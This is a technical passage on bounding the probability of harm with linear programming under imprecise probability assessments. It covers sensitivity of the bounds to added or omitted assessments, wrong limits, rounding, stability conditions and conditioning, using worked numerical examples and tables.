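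Adding a left-out assessment changes the bound exactly when no worst-case distribution satisfies it. If one does, that distribution remains in the credal set after the addition, so the bound stays the same. Conversely, if the bound stays the same, any distribution that reaches it with the assessment included was already a worst case without it.

An assessor can use this to decide what to investigate. With the loss assessment alone, the only worst case gives harm a probability of 0.005 and minor incidents a probability of 0. The table covers some further facts the operator might establish.

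| Possible further fact | Does the worst case satisfy it? | Upper probability of harm with it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents have probability at most 0.03 | yes | 0.005 |
| Minor incidents have probability at most 0.01 | yes | 0.005 |
| Minor incidents have probability at least 0.01 | no | 0.004 |
| Incidents have probability at least 0.02 | no | 0.0033 |
| At most one incident in 20 is harmful | no | 0.0017 |

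In the worst case, every incident is harmful, which anyone who has watched the system would probably find hard to believe. Each of the last three facts implies that some incidents are harmless. Documenting a lower incident rate might seem the natural step, but it doesn't lower the bound until the documented rate falls below 0.005.

Adding one assessment can make another unnecessary. With the loss ceiling and the one-in-20 fact, the worst case has a harm probability of 0.05/29 and an incident probability of 0.034. That incident probability is already above the floor of 0.02, so the floor now has a multiplier of 0.

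If there are several worst cases, checking only the one that the solver returns can mislead. Suppose harm by day and harm by night are separate worlds, each with a loss of 10, and the solver happens to put all of the 0.005 on harm by day. A ceiling of 0.003 on harm by day would exclude this distribution, but the bound would not change, because harm could happen at night instead. A second linear program checks all the worst cases by minimising the average of the new quantity while holding the probability of harm at its maximum. If the minimum is within the proposed limit, some worst case satisfies the assessment and the bound will not change.

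Testing candidates one at a time can also miss a useful combination. At the plant that needed two of its three safeguards, capping the probability that a second pair would fail together did not lower the upper probability of harm until engineers did the same for the third pair. Finding such combinations means testing candidates in pairs, which still takes little computation if the list is short.

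#### Measured gains

Published comparisons mostly add a whole class of facts at once, such as all the pairwise probabilities. The football tournament allows a finer count. Before Walley and colleagues bound team X's chances in the five possible ties, the upper probability that X wins is 0.53. Of their ten extra assessments, only three lower this figure:

| Ceiling on X's chance of winning the tie | Reduction in the upper probability |
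|---|---|
| 0.75 when X and Y are level | 0.0175 |
| 0.65 when all three are level and X beat Y | 0.0140 |
| 0.8 when X and Z are level | 0.0040 |

The other two ceilings are 1, so they exclude nothing, and the five floors affect only the lower probability. The reductions can be added because the ties are mutually exclusive. In general, how much an assessment affects the result depends on the others on the list, as with the incident floor.

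Extra information never loosens the bounds from the exact linear program, but it may loosen bounds from formulas. According to *Lower Bounds on the Probability of a Finite Union of Events* (2014), a published bound that uses information about triples of events is not necessarily tighter than bounds that use only pairs. *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming* (2003) makes a similar case for the program in structural engineering, where the older formulas for joint failures give different bounds if the components are listed in a different order. The linear program doesn't depend on the order, gives the narrowest bounds that the available information allows, and accepts an incomplete set of component probabilities.

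### Leaving out a world

Leaving a world off the list amounts to assessing its probability as 0. If that assessment is false, the bound on harm may be false too.

Suppose some injuries come to light only weeks later, and the operator's log records a loss of 2 for them instead of 10. This adds a fourth world, in which harm and an incident both occur and the recorded loss is 2. In the worst case, this world now has probability 0.025 and "no incident" has the rest. The average loss is $2\times0.025=0.05$, and the probability of an incident is above the floor of 0.02. The upper probability of harm rises more than sevenfold, from 0.0033 to 0.025, although both assessments are as true as before.

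The old certificate fails in the new world, where (loss − incident indicator)/9 must be at least the harm indicator, 1, but is only $(2-1)/9$. A multiplier of 1/2 on the loss alone gives a valid certificate for the longer list, with value 0.025.

| Recorded loss in the added harm world | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 |

Adding an omitted world can raise the bound even if nobody is harmed in it. Suppose the operator also counts near misses as incidents, with a recorded loss of 0. Near misses can then account for most of the incident floor without using any of the loss allowance, so the whole allowance is left for harm and the bound goes back to 0.005.

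Similarly, a left-out world raises the bound exactly when every best certificate fails its inequality in that world. The operator's certificate fails in any harm world with a recorded loss below 10 and in any harmless incident with a recorded loss below 1. A reviewer could ask the people who run the system whether they have ever seen either case.

Column generation applies this test by computer, so stopping the search early may give a value that is too low. But it can only search combinations of facts already in the model, so it can't compute a reduced cost for a kind of event that nobody has thought of.

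A world can also stand for several variants with different losses. Using the smallest recorded loss that any harmful variant could have, here 2, gives a valid bound without listing the variants. A catch-all harm world, like the guardrail's "none of these" theory, can cover worlds that nobody can describe. If it counts as an incident with no recorded loss and its probability is capped at 0.001, the operator's bound rises to 0.0044.

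### When a limit has the wrong value

The inequalities that a certificate must pass involve the worlds and the quantities, but not the limits 0.05 and 0.02. The old multipliers therefore still prove a bound after the limits change. If the average loss is at most $L$ and incidents have probability at least $F$, then

$$P(H)\ \le\ \frac{L-F}{9}.$$

If the true average loss is 0.06, the bound becomes 0.04/9, or 0.0044, without solving the linear program again. In general, if the true average of each $g_i$ exceeds its limit by at most $e_i$, the probability of harm is at most the old bound plus $\sum_i\lambda_i e_i$. Errors in an assessment with a multiplier of 0 don't affect the bound, however large they are.

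The formula also gives the largest error that would leave a decision unchanged. If a regulator's limit on the probability of harm is 0.005, the average loss could be as high as 0.065 before the bound exceeded that limit.

The new bound from the old multipliers is always valid but not always the sharpest. In the table, the incident floor stays at 0.02 while the loss limit varies.

| Limit on average loss | Bound from the old multipliers | Upper probability of harm |
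|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0011 | none (sure loss) |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.06 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 0.20 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 0.50 | 0.0533 | 0.0500 |
| 1.00 | 0.1089 | 0.1000 |

When the loss limit is above 0.2, the worst case meets the incident floor without any minor incidents. The floor then no longer affects the bound, and each extra unit of allowed loss adds 1/10 to the bound instead of 1/9.

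This slope cannot increase as the limit rises, because the upper probability is *concave* in the limits. An equal mixture of the worst-case distributions for two sets of limits satisfies the average of those limits, and its probability of harm is the average of the two upper probabilities. The upper probability at the average limits is therefore at least the average of the two upper probabilities. The same argument works for unequal mixtures, with weighted averages.

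Because the upper probability is concave in the limits, the multiplier $\lambda$ on a limit bounds the error when that limit is too low. If the limit should have been higher by $e$, the upper probability should have been higher by at most $\lambda e$, however large $e$ is. If the limit could have been lower by $e$, tightening it lowers the upper probability by at least $\lambda e$, and perhaps by much more. So when the multiplier is small, loosening the limit cannot raise the upper probability much, but tightening it may still lower the upper probability a lot. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe the same asymmetry for minimisation, where the signs are reversed, in *Convex Optimization*. The asymmetry suits a bound on harm, because an assessment whose limit is too high is still true.

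We can also use the multipliers to bound the effect of errors in the assessed quantities, such as the recorded losses. If the entered values of $g_i$ differ from the correct ones by at most $\eta$ in every world, the average also differs by at most $\eta$, so the error in the bound is at most $\lambda_i\eta$. The operator's loss has a multiplier of 1/9, so an error of 0.01 in every recorded loss changes the bound by at most about 0.001. The same error can matter more when the multiplier is large.

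### An answer that halves when 2/3 becomes 0.667

Troffaes and Hable adapt an example from the mathematician Stephen Robinson. There are four possible outcomes, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and two assessments:

$$x_a+\tfrac23x_b+2x_d\ \le\ \tfrac12,\qquad x_b+3x_c\ \le\ \tfrac32,$$

where $x_a$ is the probability of $a$, and so on. The task is to maximise $2x_b+2x_c$. This is twice the probability of "$b$ or $c$", so if those are the harmful outcomes, the upper probability of harm is half the answer.

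Because the four probabilities sum to 1, multiplying the first assessment by 3 and adding the second gives $3+3x_d \le 3$. So $x_d$ must be 0, and both assessments must hold with equality. The remaining distributions range from one with probability 1/2 on $a$ and 1/2 on $c$ to one with 3/4 on $b$ and 1/4 on $c$. The second gives the maximum, 2.

Now raise the coefficient 2/3 to $2/3+\varepsilon$. The same sum gives

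$$3+3x_d+3\varepsilon x_b\ \le\ 3,$$

so $x_b$ must be 0 as well, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Only the distribution with 1/2 on $a$ and 1/2 on $c$ survives, and the answer drops to 1. An analyst who rounds 2/3 to 0.667 would report an upper probability of harm of 1/2, while one who cuts it off at 0.666 would correctly report 1.

Troffaes and Hable print the changed coefficient as $2/3-\varepsilon$, which must be a slip. A smaller coefficient loosens the assessment, so every distribution that was allowed before is still allowed, and the answer stays at 2.

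With 2/3 rounded to 0.667, any certificate for the answer 1 needs a multiplier of at least 4,000 on the first assessment and about 1,330 on the second. The rounding error is 1/3,000, and it affects only outcome $b$, which has probability 3/4 in the correct worst case. The product $4000\times\frac{1}{3000}\times\frac34$ is 1, exactly the amount by which the answer is wrong. An analyst who saw a multiplier of 4,000 next to a number known to three decimal places would have good reason to distrust the result.

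### The stability condition

*A Characterization of Stability in Linear Programming* (Robinson, 1977) proves that the solutions of any linear program with finitely many variables and constraints are stable under small changes in the data exactly when the sets of optimal primal and dual solutions are both bounded. Probabilities never exceed 1, so for natural extension only the dual multipliers can be unbounded. They are unbounded in the four-outcome example, because with the original coefficient, multipliers of $3t$ and $t$ and a constant of $2-3t$ prove the answer 2 for every $t\ge0$.

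Troffaes and Hable translate the theorem into conditions on the assessments. Natural extension is stable exactly when a single distribution puts the average of every $g_i$ strictly below its limit. Equivalently, the assessments still avoid sure loss after any sufficiently small tightening of the limits. The condition doesn't depend on harm or any other target, so a list of assessments that meets it is stable for every target. It also doesn't matter whether one solves the primal or the dual.

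We can see why room to spare is enough by bounding the multipliers. Suppose some distribution $q$ is at least $s$ below every limit, and let $V$ be the upper probability of harm. Averaging a best certificate over $q$ gives a number that is at least 0 and at most $V-s\sum_i\lambda_i$. Hence

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\ \le\ \frac{V}{s}.$$

For the operator, a distribution with a 3.5% chance of a minor incident and no harm satisfies both limits with a margin of 0.015. The multipliers can therefore add up to at most $0.00333/0.015=2/9$, and they add up to exactly that. Finding the largest possible $s$ is itself a linear program, so one can run this check before asking about harm.

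*Some perturbation theory for linear programming* (1994) proves that the optimal value of any linear program is sensitive only if a small change in the data would make the primal or the dual infeasible. For natural extension the dual always stays feasible, because a large enough constant satisfies all its inequalities. A sensitive bound is therefore a sign that the assessments are close to contradicting one another.

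#### Exact values and zeros

An exact assessment such as "the probability is 0.01" breaks the condition, because it sets the upper and lower bounds to the same number and no distribution lies strictly between them. The multipliers on the two bounds can rise together without changing the certificate, so they are unbounded. This seems to be a problem for most of the examples in the report, including the three safeguards with exact failure rates.

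Often the problem is only how the assessments are written. Troffaes and Hable give an example with two worlds whose probabilities have upper bounds of 2/3 and 1/3. The bounds sum to 1, so each probability must equal its bound. Lowering the first bound by any amount, for example by truncating it to 0.666, makes the linear program infeasible. The single equation that sets the first world's probability to 2/3 describes the same credal set, and small errors in that equation change the answer only slightly. Troffaes and Hable call this a *stable representation*.

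A stable representation exists exactly when some distribution in the credal set gives every world a positive probability, or equivalently when every world has a positive upper probability. The three safeguards meet this condition because independence gives all eight combinations of failures a positive probability. The football forecaster's list of 27 exact probabilities also meets it, but one of them follows from the other 26, and including it could let a rounding error cause sure loss.

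Rewriting can't repair an upper bound of exactly 0 on the probability of a world. No distribution can give the world a negative probability, so even the smallest error in the wrong direction makes the credal set empty. The four-outcome example has the same defect, because its assessments together force $x_d=0$ even though no zero appears in them.

### Troffaes and Hable's remedies

The simplest remedy is to loosen every limit a little by mixing it with the largest value its quantity can take. The new limit is

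$$(1-\alpha)\,b_i+\alpha\,\max_\omega g_i(\omega).$$

Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, however small, makes a list that avoids sure loss stable. But a tiny $\alpha$ doesn't necessarily undo an error that someone has already made. For the example with 0.667 in place of 2/3, the answer depends on $\alpha$ as follows:

| $\alpha$ | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1.08 |
| 0.0001 | 1.80 |
| 0.001 | 2 |

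The amount of mixing, $\alpha$, has to exceed the rounding error, but for rare harms it can't be too large. The operator's list is already stable, and mixing it with $\alpha=0.01$ would raise the bound from 0.0033 to 0.0144, because the recorded loss can be as high as 10. With $\alpha=0.0001$ the bound is 0.00344. So the errors in the numbers must be much smaller than the probability of harm in question, or there is no good choice of $\alpha$.

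An assessor who insists on exact values can use software to find redundant assessments and ceilings that can only hold with equality, and then rewrite the list. Troffaes and Hable warn that the assessor must then confirm that they believe the equalities. In their four-outcome example, the assessor would have to agree that $d$ never happens, a strong claim that neither assessment states directly. If some worlds have upper probability 0, the assessor can mix the assessments with a distribution that gives every world the same probability. This shifts exact values slightly but keeps them exact, and a stable representation then always exists. Troffaes and Hable recommend loosening the limits if the assessor is in doubt.

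For a bound on harm, it is often easier to delete every assessment with a multiplier of 0. The certificate doesn't use these assessments, so the bound stays the same. For the safeguards, this removes the lower limits on the failure rates and leaves the upper limits, which a plant with no failures satisfies with slack.

### Repairing a contradiction

If the list incurs sure loss, someone has to loosen it, and the smallest repair can be the most misleading. For example, the operator's ceiling of 0.05 on the average loss contradicts a floor of 0.06 on the probability of an incident. Raising the ceiling to 0.06, lowering the floor to 0.05, or moving both to 0.055 removes the contradiction. But each of these repairs forces the average loss to equal the probability of an incident, which is possible only if harm has probability 0. The upper probability of harm is then 0, even though the original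 evidence was inconsistent.

Quaeghebeur's *Characterizing coherence, correcting incoherence* treats the choice among repairs as a linear program with several objectives, since a repair that loosens one limit less must loosen another more. One cautious way to combine the repairs is to take the loosest value that each limit has in any of them. Here those values are a ceiling of 0.06 and a floor of 0.05, which give a bound of 0.01/9, or 0.0011. This is still lower than the 0.005 that the original loss ceiling gives by itself. It is safer to find out which assessment is false before computing anything, or to compute the bound with each suspect assessment removed in turn and report the highest. Removing the loss ceiling raises the bound to 1.

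### Jumps after new evidence

Troffaes and Hable's results cover unconditional questions and leave conditional ones open. Cattaneo's *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods* (2013) gives a small example of how conditioning can make a bound jump after a small change in an assessment. A quantity can be 1, 2 or 3, and the only assessment is a floor on its average. We then learn that the value is not 2. If the floor was 1.99, the lower bound on the average falls to 1, but if the floor was 2.01, the bound stays at 2.01.

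The reverse case is a bound on harm. Suppose level 3 is harmful and the assessment is a ceiling on the average level. After learning that the level is not 2, the upper probability of harm is 0.495 with a ceiling of 1.99 and 1 with a ceiling of 2.01. A ceiling below 2 requires level 1 to have positive probability. With a ceiling of 2 or more, level 2 may be certain, so the conditioning event may again have probability 0. The assessment meets the stability condition because the level could always be 1, so the condition does not reveal this problem with conditional probabilities. The practical check is to repeat the calculation with the ceiling moved slightly up and down.

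Cattaneo concedes that this example is artificial, but he also objects to the common claim that imprecise probabilities are automatically robust because they avoid doubtful assumptions. Somebody still has to choose the bounds, and several choices may be equally reasonable. He illustrates this with the imprecise Dirichlet model, which predicts the next trial from past counts using a whole family of prior distributions. A parameter $s$ sets how much weight the priors have compared with the data. After six successes and one failure, the upper probability that the next trial fails is

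$$\frac{1+s}{7+s},$$

which is 0.25 for $s=1$ and 0.33 for $s=2$, the two most popular choices. In Cattaneo's example, a cautious bettor offered odds of 4 to 1 bets on success with $s=1$ and on failure with $s=2$.

The objection is fair, and it applies to every limit in this report. An upper probability of 0.0033 depends on someone's choice of 0.05 and 0.02, just as a single estimate would depend on someone's choice of distribution. The linear program also gives a multiplier for each choice, which is the rate at which the upper probability changes as that number changes. The parameter $s$ has no multiplier, because it selects the family of priors instead of limiting an average, so the only way to learn how much it matters is to try other values.
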